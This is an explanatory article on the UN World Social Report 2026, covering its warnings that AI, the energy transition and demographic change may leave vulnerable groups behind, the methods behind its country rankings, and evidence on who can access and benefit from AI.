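# The UN World Social Report 2026: how AI, the energy transition and demographic change can leave vulnerable people behind

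## What the report is and what it warns of

The *World Social Report 2026* is a report by the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) on social inequality during rapid economic and technological change. UN DESA published it on 15 October 2026 under the title *The New Economics of Social Inclusion: Making Transformations Work for All*. The department uses "transformation" to mean a large economic, digital or energy change in a country, such as the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) or a switch from coal to solar power. It warns that these changes, and the demographic shifts alongside them, can leave disadvantaged people further behind. It also claims that countries that include those people early will produce more than countries that wait.

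The report came out on 15 October, not 5 October as Inter Press Service's *Prioritize Social Inclusion as Rapid Transformations Risk Leaving Millions Behind* (2026) states. In a media advisory of 12 October, the United Nations (2026) embargoed the report until 12:30 pm New York time on the 15th, and the UN's own news service covered it as new that day.

### Authorship and standing

UN DESA is part of the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff who work under the Secretary-General. It collects and analyses statistics for the member states, supports their negotiations in UN bodies, and helps governments turn UN agreements into national programmes. Rashmi Banga, who heads the research branch of its Economic Analysis and Policy Division, led a core team of eight on the 2026 edition. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote the foreword.

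The United Nations dates the World Social Report series to 1952, and for decades it was called the *Report on the World Social Situation*. According to UN DESA's *About the World Social Report (WSR)*, the General Assembly asked in 2001 for an edition every two years instead of every four. UN DESA calls the report its flagship publication on social development and intends it as a background document for discussions between governments. The report offers data, analysis and non-binding recommendations. Any influence it has comes from ministries, delegations and campaigners who use its figures and proposals.

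UN DESA is also not neutral. It describes itself as the home of the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims for 2030 that include ending poverty and reducing inequality. Its statisticians compile figures that researchers everywhere use, but the department has a mandate to promote the policies that the figures support. That is a reason to assess UN DESA's conclusions separately from its measurements, though not to distrust the measurements.

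### The change from the 2025 edition

*World Social Report 2025*, subtitled *A New Policy Consensus to Accelerate Social Progress*, had appeared eighteen months earlier and focused instead on insecurity, inequality and distrust. According to United Nations University's *New UN Report Warns of Global Social Crisis* (2025), the press release for that edition, more than 2.8 billion people lived on between $2.15 and $6.85 a day, around 60 per cent of people worried about losing their job and failing to find another, and over half of the world's population had little or no trust in their government. UN DESA described a vicious cycle in which insecurity and inequality reduce trust, and governments that people distrust have less room to adopt policies that would make lives more secure. To address this, it proposed a new consensus built on equity, economic security for all, and solidarity.

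The 2026 report rests its case much more on growth than the 2025 edition did. In the foreword, Guterres describes inclusion as a driver of resilient economies, and the title presents the report as a work of economics. Different people wrote the two editions, which may explain part of the shift. The Division for Inclusive Social Development prepared the 2025 report with UNU-WIDER, a United Nations University institute for development economics in Helsinki, while the department's economists wrote the 2026 report.

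Both the worry about AI and the new slogan had precedents, though. ICSW's *World Social Report 2025*, a summary of the earlier edition, lists AI as a threat to middle-skilled jobs and notes that climate shocks do the most harm to the poorest. In October 2025, UN DESA held a policy dialogue in New York with a panel on "the new economics of social inclusion". According to IISD, which reports on UN meetings, the economist Jayati Ghosh called for taxes on corporations and the very rich, and Eudine Barriteau, formerly of the University of the West Indies, argued that women's participation in the economy raises national output. Barriteau's point is close to the thesis that UN DESA published a year later.

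### The main terms

Social inclusion means people's actual ability to take part in work, services and decisions, whatever their income, sex, age, disability or origin. Legal rights alone do not guarantee this ability. For example, a woman may have the right to open a bank account but no bank within a day's travel. The Inter-Agency Task Force's *Synthesis of Key Messages* (2025), a brief by UN bodies, traces the concept to the 1995 World Summit for Social Development in Copenhagen, where governments spoke of "social integration" and of a society for all. The brief connects inclusion with non-discrimination, equality of opportunity, security and participation.

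Informal employment is work without legal protection or social insurance, such as unregistered street trade or day labour. It covered 58 per cent of the world's workers in 2025, according to Xinhua's *UN report urges social inclusion amid rapid global transformation* (2026), which took the figure from UN DESA. A policy that reaches workers only through registered employers will therefore miss most of them.

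UN DESA uses NEET for the share of young people who are "not in employment, education or training". In 2025 the share among women aged 15 to 24 was 27 per cent. The measure is wider than youth unemployment because statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. A 20-year-old who stays at home to care for a child or a sick parent is NEET but not unemployed.

Social protection means public cash and insurance schemes, such as pensions, child benefits, unemployment pay and health cover. Some schemes pay only people who have contributed, usually through an employer, so they do not cover most informal workers. Others are funded by general taxation and can cover anyone.

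The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 1, where one person has everything. It is the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the average income. If half of a population had nothing and the other half shared all income equally, the coefficient would be 0.5. Because it reduces a whole distribution to one number, two countries can have the same coefficient even if one has very poor people at the bottom and the other has very rich people at the top.

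Claims about rising inequality also depend on whether one counts countries or people. In the 2026 edition, UN DESA counts over 50 countries, 23 of them high-income, where incomes were more unequal in 2024 than in 2000. According to the 2025 press release, 65 per cent of the world's population lived in countries where income inequality was growing. The two figures need not conflict, because a few very populous countries can contain most of the world's population. Both show that the rise is widespread, but neither shows how large it was.

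Multidimensional poverty means facing several deprivations at once, whatever a household's income. The best-known measure is an index from the UN Development Programme and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative. It scores households on ten indicators of health, education and living standards, and counts a household as poor if its weighted deprivations reach one third of the total. A household where someone is undernourished and nobody has completed six years of school counts as poor even if it has electricity, clean water and a solid floor. According to Inter Press Service, UN DESA puts the number of people in multidimensional poverty at 1.1 billion.

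### How transformations can leave people behind

UN DESA warns that the new technologies widen the gaps between disadvantaged groups and everybody else. People need specialised skills and access to equipment to benefit from these technologies, and disadvantaged groups have less of both. Those who are left out at the start also find it harder to catch up later.

UN News' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026) lists the groups that UN DESA considers particularly vulnerable: women, young people, older persons, persons with disabilities, migrants, Indigenous Peoples and low-income communities. Together they make up well over half of humanity. The list is best read as a set of characteristics that raise a person's risk, because it includes a well-paid female engineer in Singapore but may exclude an unemployed 45-year-old coal miner unless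 his whole community is poor. Risks also accumulate, so an older migrant woman on a low income faces several barriers at once.

Suppose, for example, that employers in a town start advertising vacancies only online and asking for some experience with AI tools. A graduate with a laptop applies the same week. A street trader of the same age, who shares a phone with two relatives and buys data by the day, never sees the advertisement. A year later, the graduate has learned the next generation of tools at work, and the next vacancy requires experience with them. Nobody excluded the trader on purpose, and the trader has no less money than before. But the gap between them has grown, and a cheap laptop would no longer close it because the trader also lacks the experience.

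The widening of the gaps is the step in this argument most likely to have exceptions, because a technology can help people at the bottom more than those at the top. Inter Press Service reports that UN DESA itself sees potential for AI to raise farm productivity and bring real gains to rural communities. Whether it does depends on whether people there have affordable connections and digital skills.

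The report's case for acting soon depends on its claim that people who are left behind will struggle to catch up. If they could join cheaply a few years later, governments could let the technology mature and spread the benefits afterwards. Many people in poor countries, for example, never had a landline and went directly to mobile phones once these became cheap. But falling prices help much less when people have missed four years of school, or work experience that others gained in the meantime. UN DESA's claim is therefore stronger for exclusion that affects skills and careers than for a simple lack of equipment.

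The foreword is more cautious than the headlines about people left behind. In it, Guterres writes that economic progress "does not automatically translate into social inclusion". He argues that growth alone is not enough and that public policy and institutions make a difference, but leaves open whether progress harms anybody. UN DESA's evidence is a comparison of 168 countries on a new dashboard. Annabaa's *التنمية غير المتكافئة.. حين يتقدم الاقتصاد ويتخلف المجتمع*, an Arabic summary of the report, highlights the finding that countries with similar incomes differ in how they distribute the gains from development. Income alone therefore does not determine how the gains are distributed. The finding does not by itself prove that policy made the difference, because countries with similar incomes also differ in history, size and exports.

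### Inclusion as an economic necessity

UN DESA treats participation as one of the causes of growth, so it counts spending on schools, health care, social protection and internet access as investment in a productive economy. An older view puts growth first and treats inclusion, through redistribution, as something a country can afford afterwards.

According to UN News, opportunities for marginalised groups enlarge the workforce, add to people's skills and health (human capital), bring in more inventors and entrepreneurs, spread productivity gains more widely and improve the allocation of labour. Labour is poorly allocated if, for example, employers will not hire women as engineers. Some women who would have been excellent engineers then do other work, less able men fill the posts, and the economy loses output even though everyone has a job. UN DESA estimates that countries that postpone investment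 in social protection by ten years lose 12 per cent of economic output.

Guterres called inclusion both a moral imperative and an economic necessity. The economic argument is strongest for young people and for women whom employers keep out of jobs they could do, because they may have decades of work ahead. It is much weaker for a person of 85 or someone whose disability is too severe for paid work. Both belong to groups on UN DESA's list, but a government that spent money only where it expected a return in output would put them last, so the case for including them has to rest on moral grounds.

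In his video message for the launch, Guterres said, "Transformations are inevitable. Inequality and exclusion are not." Most of the coverage repeated this line. Its second sentence is the report's main point, but the first is more debatable. Population ageing is nearly inevitable, because the people who will be old in 2050 are already alive, but governments and companies decide how fast to introduce AI and new energy systems, and for what purposes. At UN DESA's own dialogue in 2025, the demographer Parfait Eloundou-Enyegue said that people have the tools to steer such trends, and Banga told reporters at the launch that good governance of AI is critical to prevent bias. On a generous reading, Guterres means that no country can opt out of these changes altogether, though much about their form is still undecided.

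UN DESA groups its advice under four priorities: build people's capacity to adapt, connect everyone to the new economy, make labour markets work for people, and promote shared prosperity. Guterres also appealed to governments to honour the agreements they made in Doha and Sevilla in 2025, since many of the countries with the most to do have the least money for it.

UN DESA also wants governments to stop judging success mainly by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, and to look also at poverty, access to education and health care, job security, inequality and the environment. This is in slight tension with UN DESA's own case for inclusion, which rests partly on lost output. The two are compatible if GDP remains one measure among several. The economist José Antonio Ocampo took this view at the 2025 dialogue, saying that the new measures complement GDP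 and do not replace it. A finance minister who cares only about GDP can then accept the economic argument, while the other measures show gains for people whose inclusion adds nothing to output.

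## How the report compares 168 countries

The Socially Inclusive Transformation (SIT) dashboard, a new set of statistics on 168 countries from 2000 to 2024, is UN DESA's main evidence that economic progress does not automatically bring inclusion. One side covers economic, digital and energy transformation, and the other covers social and economic inclusion. According to Annabaa, UN DESA took its indicators of work, basic services and access to technology from databases of the UN, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization. The comparison can therefore be no better than the national statistics in those databases. Sweden can track incomes every year through tax registers, but in some poor countries the last household survey is ten years old and statisticians have to estimate more recent figures.

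Rashmi Banga, who led the team behind the report, presented its main result at the launch. According to Inter Press Service, Malta, Ireland, the United States, Singapore and China perform best on transformation, but none is among the five most inclusive countries, which are mainly European. Oktay (2026), in *BM'nin raporu, dönüşüm yaşayan toplumlardaki kapsayıcılık sorununa işaret ediyor*, an article for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that Banga spoke of four leading countries, not five, and called the result "empirical evidence" that transformation does not bring inclusion by itself.

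"Transformation" can mean a country's current level or how much it has changed, and the leaders differ depending on which is measured. Banga spoke of 25 years of progress, which suggests change, and China fits that description. But the United States was already rich and well connected in 2000, so its place among the leaders suggests that levels count too. If UN DESA ranked countries by change in one list and by level in the other, the main result of separate top fives would be unsurprising, because countries that were already rich, connected and inclusive in 2000 had the least room to improve.

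### How to build a composite score

Strictly speaking, a dashboard shows several readings side by side, like the speedometer and fuel gauge in a car. To rank countries overall, statisticians have to combine the readings into a single number, called a composite index. They first convert the indicators to a common scale, because different units, such as dollars and percentages, can't be added together. Then they give each indicator a weight and take the weighted average.

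This example uses three invented countries and three indicators of transformation: output per worker, the share of people online, and the share of electricity from renewable sources. A common way to scale each indicator is to choose a floor and a ceiling, subtract the floor from a country's value, and divide the result by the difference between the ceiling and the floor. With a floor of $10,000 and a ceiling of $110,000, an output of $100,000 per worker becomes 0.9. With a floor of 20 per cent and a ceiling of 100 per cent, having 92 per cent of people online also becomes 0.9. With a floor of zero and a ceiling of 80 per cent, a renewable share of 16 per cent becomes 0.2.

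| Country | Economy | Digital | Energy | Score with equal weights | Score with half the weight on energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.633 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.650 | 0.600 |

With equal weights, A comes first, C second and B last. If energy gets half the weight and the other two indicators a quarter each, the order reverses. The choice of ceiling can also change the ranking. If the statisticians give full marks for 40 per cent renewable electricity, A's energy score rises to 0.4, C's to 0.9 and B's to the maximum of 1, and C comes first with equal weights.

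An ordinary average also lets a country make up for a very poor result in one area with very good results elsewhere. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, reduces this effect. With the original ceiling, A then falls to 0.55, behind B at 0.62 and C at 0.63, because its one low score pulls down the product. Which average is better depends on what the index is for. For example, a climate ministry will mind if a country with fast internet has dirty power, while an investor may not.

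### What separate top fives can show

Banga's result concerns at most ten of the 168 countries, so it doesn't show that transformation and inclusion have little to do with each other. Two rankings can agree almost perfectly even if their top fives have no country in common. This would happen if the five leaders on transformation ranked sixth to tenth on inclusion, the five leaders on inclusion ranked sixth to tenth on transformation, and each of the other 158 countries had the same rank on both.

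The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n countries, and d as the difference between a country's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If the leaders keep their order within each group of five, ten countries have a difference of 5 and the rest have a difference of 0, so the squared differences sum to 10 × 25 = 250. With n = 168, the correlation is 1 − 1,500/4,741,464, or about 0.9997. The most transformed countries would then also be among the most inclusive, and Banga could still have made the same announcement.

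That example is contrived, and the result does carry some information. If the two rankings were unrelated, their top fives would share no country about 86 per cent of the time. If the underlying scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, which most social scientists would call strong, this would still happen about one time in five. With a correlation of 0.9, it would happen less than one time in a hundred. So the result makes a very close link unlikely, but it does little to distinguish a fairly strong link from none.

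Other parts of the coverage point to a positive link. Inter Press Service reports that many African countries are falling behind, especially as new digital technologies and the energy transition spread, and many of these countries also have high poverty and little social protection. The countries that lead on inclusion are mainly in Europe, where most countries are fairly rich and well connected. A correlation across all 168 countries would probably be well above zero. It would be a fairer test than comparing the top fives, provided that UN DESA did not count the same indicator on both sides. If internet use counted as both digital transformation and access to services, the double counting would create part of the correlation.

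UN DESA's claim that transformation does not automatically bring inclusion is also a weak one, since a few countries far ahead on transformation and far behind on inclusion would be enough to support it. Sixth place out of 168 would not count as far behind. The United States may be such a country, at least on income inequality. Its Gini coefficient is a little above 0.4 in World Bank data, compared with about 0.25 in Slovakia and Slovenia, which are much poorer.

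### Countries with the same income

The finding about countries with similar incomes is more useful than the one about the top fives, although it received less attention. In Banga's version, which Oktay quotes, countries that are alike in both income and transformation often have very different results on inclusion. On a chart with income on the horizontal axis and inclusion on the vertical one, all the countries would lie on a single rising line if income alone determined inclusion. A country's vertical distance from the line is the part of its inclusion score that income does not account for.

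How much governments can influence inclusion at a given income depends on how far countries lie from the line. If inclusion runs from 0 to 1 and a typical country lies 0.02 from the line, inclusion will depend almost entirely on growth and very little on social policy. If a typical country lies 0.15 away, two countries with the same income can easily differ by 0.3, and ministers in the lower-scoring one can learn something from the other. The phrase "very different" suggests the larger distance but doesn't give its size. Some of the spread will also be noise, since an outdated survey can move a country off the line as easily as a bad policy can.

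Some economists build the comparison with peers into the index itself. *The Inclusive and Sustainable Transformation Index*, an African Development Bank working paper by Lin, Monga and Standaert, measures how far countries have developed modern industry or services while protecting the environment and including women. It adjusts for each country's level of development, so that a poor country does not come last merely because it is poor. This is a good way to judge governments but a poor way to describe people's lives, because a country can do well for its income while most of its people still have no electricity.

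UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development, has an index with separate scores for the economy, living conditions, equality and the environment. It gives China 78.7 for equality, slightly above the developed-country average of 77.2 and far above the developing-country average of 45.2. That score is consistent with China ranking outside the top five. Developed economies vary widely, from 56.3 to 100 on equality and from 11.6 to 100 on the economic score.

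UNCTAD gives Namibia 75.3 for equality, although the country has one of the most unequal income distributions in the world. The score must therefore depend largely on something other than income, such as the position of women. "Inclusiveness" in UN DESA's ranking is ambiguous in the same way, since a country could do well on it through schooling and health care while its income gap widened.

### Objections to composite indices, and the replies

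The economist Martin Ravallion, a former research director at the World Bank, called many of these measures "mashup indices" because their makers choose the components and weights freely, with little guidance from theory. The weights also imply trade-offs that few readers notice. In the invented example with equal weights, ten percentage points of renewable electricity add as much to a country's score as $12,500 of output per worker. With half the weight on energy, they add as much as $25,000. The ranking includes one of these exchange rates, though hardly anybody would defend either if it appeared on the first page.

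The standard technical guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It warns about indicators that measure nearly the same thing. For example, an index that includes both internet subscriptions and smartphone ownership counts connectivity twice, whatever the official weights are. The handbook's main remedy is sensitivity analysis, in which statisticians recalculate the index many times with different weights, scales and ways of filling gaps in the data. Malta's high rank would be solid if it stayed between first and fourth in nearly all the versions, but if it ranged from first to thirtieth, the ranking would mostly reflect its makers' choices.

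Ranks also exaggerate small differences. The SDG Index, for example, scores countries from 0 to 100 on their progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. The Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026) cautions that countries with close scores can be far apart in the ranking. A country can therefore fall ten places without anything there getting worse. For the same reason, the gap between the scores of the transformation leaders and the inclusion leaders on the SIT dashboard is more informative than their ranks.

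Defenders of composite indices reply that good procedure addresses much of this criticism. According to the *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), the SDG Index has a peer-reviewed method and has passed a statistical audit. Its makers recalculate earlier years with the current indicators and thresholds, so a country cannot rise merely because these have changed. They also publish a shorter version with 17 indicators, which reduces the errors from missing data. In April 2026 they consulted the public and received suggestions from more than 100 organisations, including about 20 national governments.

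A more basic reply is that GDP is itself a weighted sum, with prices as the weights, and so is any other summary of a whole country. Without weights, the result is a table of dozens of columns that few ministers will read. Ravallion answered that prices at least reflect what people will pay, whereas the weights in a typical index reflect a committee's opinion.

The replies are more convincing about procedure than about values. An audit can establish that the arithmetic is correct and that a ranking survives small changes in method, but it can't settle how much lost output clean electricity is worth, which is a political question. A composite index is probably most useful as a starting point for exploring the data. A reader who sees that a country ranks low on inclusion can look up whether the cause is its schools, its labour market or its treatment of women, without relying on the weights.

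### In how many countries inequality is rising

UN DESA counts more than 50 countries with rising income inequality. This count needs no weights, but it depends on other choices. If it covers the same 168 countries as the dashboard, inequality rose in roughly three in ten of them. In the rest, it fell, stayed about the same, or could not be assessed because there was too little data.

This is consistent with more positive UN figures. According to the UN's *Goal 10*, a summary of the global aim of reducing inequality, the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent were growing faster than the national average in most countries before the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have damaged the trend. Both findings can be true of the same country. For example, if the poorest 40 per cent's share of all income rises from 15 to 16 per cent and the richest tenth's share rises from 35 to 38 per cent, the share of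 everyone in between falls from 50 to 46 per cent. Assuming equal incomes within each group, the Gini coefficient then rises from 0.375 to 0.384, although the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent have grown faster than the average.

The source of the data matters at least as much. The World Bank relies on household surveys, which very rich people rarely answer or use to report all their income. The World Inequality Database, a project of academic economists, combines surveys with tax records and national accounts to capture incomes at the top. In Brazil, the two approaches show different trends. The Gini coefficient in World Bank data fell from nearly 0.6 around 2000 to a little over 0.5 in the early 2020s, but economists who added tax records found that the richest tenth kept a roughly constant share of income for most of that period.

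Estimates of India's level of inequality also differ between sources. India looks fairly equal in World Bank data because its official surveys record consumption, and rich households save much of their income. According to the World Inequality Database, the richest tenth of Indians receive more than half of all income. UN DESA's list of abbreviations includes both this database and the World Income Inequality Database, a separate collection that UNU-WIDER maintains. The number of countries with rising inequality could change considerably depending on which database UN DESA used for each country.

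A comparison of two years can also miss what happened in between. In World Bank data, inequality in China rose during the 2000s and then fell, so the direction of the trend depends on the starting year. The figure for high-income countries is the most reliable part of the count, because most of these countries run frequent surveys and have good tax data. It is also the strongest support for UN DESA's argument, because it shows that rich, technologically advanced countries can still become more unequal.

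### Replacing GDP as the main yardstick

Banga called for planners to aim for "socially inclusive transformation" instead of structural transformation, the older goal of moving workers from farms into industry and services. UN DESA's advice to rely less on GDP follows from the same aim. According to UN News, UN DESA argues that growth is not inclusive if it benefits only a small share of the population, and GDP does not show who receives the income.

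GDP can even mislead about production. In 2015 Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. The Irish statistics office now publishes an adjusted figure that removes much of the distortion. If the economic part of the SIT dashboard relies on GDP, some of Ireland's lead on transformation reflects how foreign companies account for their assets.

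Other measures can give very different results. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) compares the European Union with the United States. Between 2010 and 2023, GDP per person grew by 25 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in the EU, while a wellbeing index from the JRC rose by 1.2 points in the United States and 9.5 points in the EU. The paper also reports that by 2022 the EU had overtaken the United States in income adjusted for life expectancy and inequality. In Britain, output per hour grew by 7.2 per cent between 2005 and 2018 on the standard measure, but by 9.9 per cent if one counts unpaid work and cuts in emissions.

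One of the two co-authored the JRC study. Like any index, the comparison depends on choices. Adjusting income for life expectancy requires deciding how many dollars a year of life is worth. Using 2022 also makes Europe look better, because the pandemic and drug overdoses had reduced American life expectancy more than Europe's. Still, Americans do die younger than Europeans on average, and a comparison based only on GDP leaves this out.

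The UN's own work on alternatives to GDP, known as "Beyond GDP", has led to a concrete proposal. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General to appoint independent experts to recommend a limited number of indicators for use in every country. The group has since produced a dashboard of 31 indicators, and the next stage under the Pact is talks between governments. Brosio and Giovannini argue that this dashboard and the EU's own mandate to look beyond GDP now give policymakers a ready framework. They also cite a survey in which 81 per cent of respondents in six EU countries wanted such indicators to guide national policy, though people can ask for more information without giving anything up.

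Governments will find it harder to agree on what to do when some indicators improve and others worsen. If the 31 figures are kept separate, nobody has to defend a set of weights, but a government can publicise only those that improved. Combining them into a single index would make this harder but would revive the arguments about weights. Countries still use GDP despite decades of justified criticism, partly because it is one number that statisticians nearly everywhere calculate by the same rules, often every three months. Many of the social indicators that UN DESA wants beside it come from surveys that poor countries run every few years, so a finance minister there could see a budget's effect on output long before its effect on poverty.

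## Who can get access to AI and use it

UN DESA considers the digital divide around AI a major threat to social inclusion, according to Inter Press Service. To benefit from an AI tool, a person needs electricity, a network signal, a device and data they can afford, the ability to read and to operate the device, a tool that works in their language, and a use worth the time and money. Lacking any one of these is usually enough to exclude someone.

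### How moderate losses add up

In a hypothetical district with 1,000 adults, most of the people who reach each link also get past it.

| What a person needs | Share who have it, among those still left | Adults left |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 90% | 900 |
| A network signal | 90% | 810 |
| An affordable device and data | 80% | 648 |
| Basic and digital skills | 80% | 518 |
| A tool in their language | 70% | 363 |
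| A use that pays | 70% | 254 |

Each link excludes at most three in ten of the people who reach it, but only about a quarter of the adults use AI. A single large project can therefore add fewer users than hoped. If the government brought a signal to everyone, the number of users would rise from 254 to 282. Tools that worked in everyone's language would instead raise it to 363.

Percentages from real surveys are harder to combine because each one usually describes the whole population. If the percentages in the table applied to all 1,000 adults, there could be as many as 700 users if the people who lacked one thing also lacked the others, or none if these groups overlapped as little as possible. In practice, poverty causes many of the gaps, so they overlap a good deal. More people can therefore use AI than multiplying the percentages would suggest, but those left out need several kinds of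 help at once.

### Who is online

According to UN DESA, 2.2 billion people, or 26 per cent of the world's population, had no internet access in 2025. This matches the original estimate by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2025), the UN agency for digital technologies. On 3 November 2026, after UN DESA had published its report, ITU (2026) revised the 2025 figure to 2.1 billion and estimated that 2 billion people, or 24 per cent, were offline in 2026.

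ITU counts 6.3 billion people as online, but that includes anyone who has used the internet in the past three months, on any device. A woman who sent one message on her brother's phone counts the same as a programmer in Seoul. The number of people who could use AI regularly is probably well below 6.3 billion.

Internet use varies most with income. In 2026, 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. The figures are 82 per cent in towns and 63 per cent in the countryside. The gap between men and women is smaller, at 79 per cent to 74 per cent, but it means that over 200 million more men than women are online.

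The year before, ITU's figure for low-income countries was only 23 per cent (Odendaal, 2026, *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*). The difference does not measure one year's growth, because ITU re-estimates past years when new surveys arrive. The figure for high-income countries fell from 94 to 93 per cent between the same two editions, which is unlikely to reflect a real fall in internet use.

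About 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, so roughly seven out of eight people who are offline have coverage but don't use it. Some of them are among the 730 million people without electricity. 3G is enough for a text chatbot, but it is slow for video lessons or for sending many photographs of diseased crops. 5G networks reach 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones.

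Cost and equipment explain more of the gap in access. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and fewer own a smartphone. Mobile data is usually considered affordable if a basic package costs no more than 2 per cent of average national income per person. The median price worldwide is 1.2 per cent, but in the least developed countries, a UN category of mostly very poor states, it is 6.1 per cent. Someone there with half the average income would have to spend over 12 per cent of their own income on the package.

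Skills and language also limit who can use AI. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, 89 per cent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't read and understand a simple text. Speakers of African languages also get much poorer results from AI than people who write in English or French, even with the biggest models. In the bank's survey, more than three quarters of the 24 governments from low- and lower-middle-income economies named poor AI support for local languages as an important barrier.

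### How many people use AI

Estimates of AI use differ widely because researchers count different things. The World Bank uses web traffic to compare ChatGPT use across countries. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries.

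These are shares of internet users. Multiplying them by the share of people online gives the share of the whole population that used ChatGPT, which was nearly one in four in high-income countries and about one in 500 in low-income countries. The gap is about 35 to one among internet users and roughly 100 to one among all people.

ChatGPT traffic data leave out a lot of AI use. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where people use DeepSeek and other Chinese chatbots, so the 5.8 per cent figure understates AI use in upper-middle-income countries. The data also miss people who reach AI through another service, such as the teachers in Sierra Leone who ask an AI assistant questions on WhatsApp. The figures are over a year and a half old, but the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (April 2026) still puts low-income countries' share of ChatGPT use below 1 per cent, although those countries have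 about 8 per cent of the world's population.

A survey of firms found much more even use across countries. In 2026 the bank interviewed managers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States, with samples ranging from 358 firms in Jordan to 1,355 in India. On average, about a fifth of small firms in the six developing countries used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of all workers are self-employed, and many of the rest work on farms or in businesses too small for the sample. The survey also records only whether a firm uses a chatbot, so a shop that tried one for a single advertisement may count the same as a company that uses one to run its customer service.

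The two measurements are compatible. AI has spread quickly among better-off and better-connected people in developing countries, and more than half of the users of four leading chatbots lived in these countries in 2025. Developing countries are still under-represented, because they have more than 80 per cent of the world's population. The largest gap is between people in the poorest countries and everyone else, and surveys of registered firms can't measure it.

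### Whether AI will widen the gaps

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, supports UN DESA's concern. According to the United Nations' *AI explained*, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence for governments but do not regulate. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027.

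AI investment and adoption are uneven, with the United States and China dominating both the leading models and the computers that run them, according to *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (The News International, 2026), which covers the UN scientific panel's preliminary report. The panel found that generative AI works well in English and other widely used languages but excludes most languages or performs much worse in them. It expects the benefits to be distributed unequally unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

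The World Bank is more hopeful, mainly because of what it calls "small AI". The term covers models small enough to run offline on a phone, models trained for a single task such as recognising a crop disease, and large models that people reach by text message or an ordinary phone call. Smaller models have improved quickly. Between 2022 and 2024, the smallest model that could match the first ChatGPT shrank from 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to 3.8 billion.

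Small AI removes some of the requirements for using AI. For example, Ask Viamo Anything, which people have used in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, answers spoken questions over a normal phone call, so callers don't need a smartphone, internet access or the ability to read. If such a service raised the shares for devices and for skills in the invented district from 80 to 95 per cent each, the number of users would rise from 254 to 358. But the 43 per cent of people in low-income countries who own no phone can use the service only if they borrow one, and callers must speak a language it supports.

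The case for small AI is strongest where people have no expert to turn to. In Nigeria, one public farm adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, and all low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. An AI adviser too mediocre to help a Dutch dairy farmer may be the only adviser a Nigerian cassava grower ever has. On this view, comparing how a poor farmer does with and without the tool is more relevant than the panel's comparison between rich and poor countries.

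Both comparisons can be correct, as World Bank projections illustrate. In the bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing countries. Both groups grow faster, but the developing countries' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points, so they catch up less than half as fast. On current trends, the bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing countries, and it attributes about two thirds of that difference to wider adoption in advanced economies. Better access could close much of the difference, but not all.

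Gaps can also widen within a poor country. In Kenya, small business owners received advice on stock, customers and marketing from an AI assistant on WhatsApp. They all had a phone, an internet connection and the assistant, but only businesses that were already doing well benefited. Their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and at applying it.

The panel and the World Bank disagree about what governments should pay for first. The panel's suggestions include local infrastructure such as data centres. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said that developing countries need neither large models nor big data centres to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. The bank advises them to adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and to leave building leading models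 to the few countries that can afford it. This order seems right for a low-income country, since a data centre does not help people who have no phone. The panel's worry about depending on a few foreign companies is still reasonable, because a supplier can raise its prices once a health ministry relies on its software. Models that anyone may download and run reduce this risk.

The bank doesn't expect the market to supply small AI by itself. A company that adapts a model to a language with two million poor speakers may never recover the cost, even if the tool is worth far more than that to its users. The bank and the UN bodies largely agree that this is a reason to spend public money.

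### What field trials have found

The most precise evidence comes from teaching. In Ghana, researchers randomly assigned pupils to use Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Pupils used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at a running cost of about $5 per pupil. Their scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils' scores, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the group to above about 64 per cent of it.

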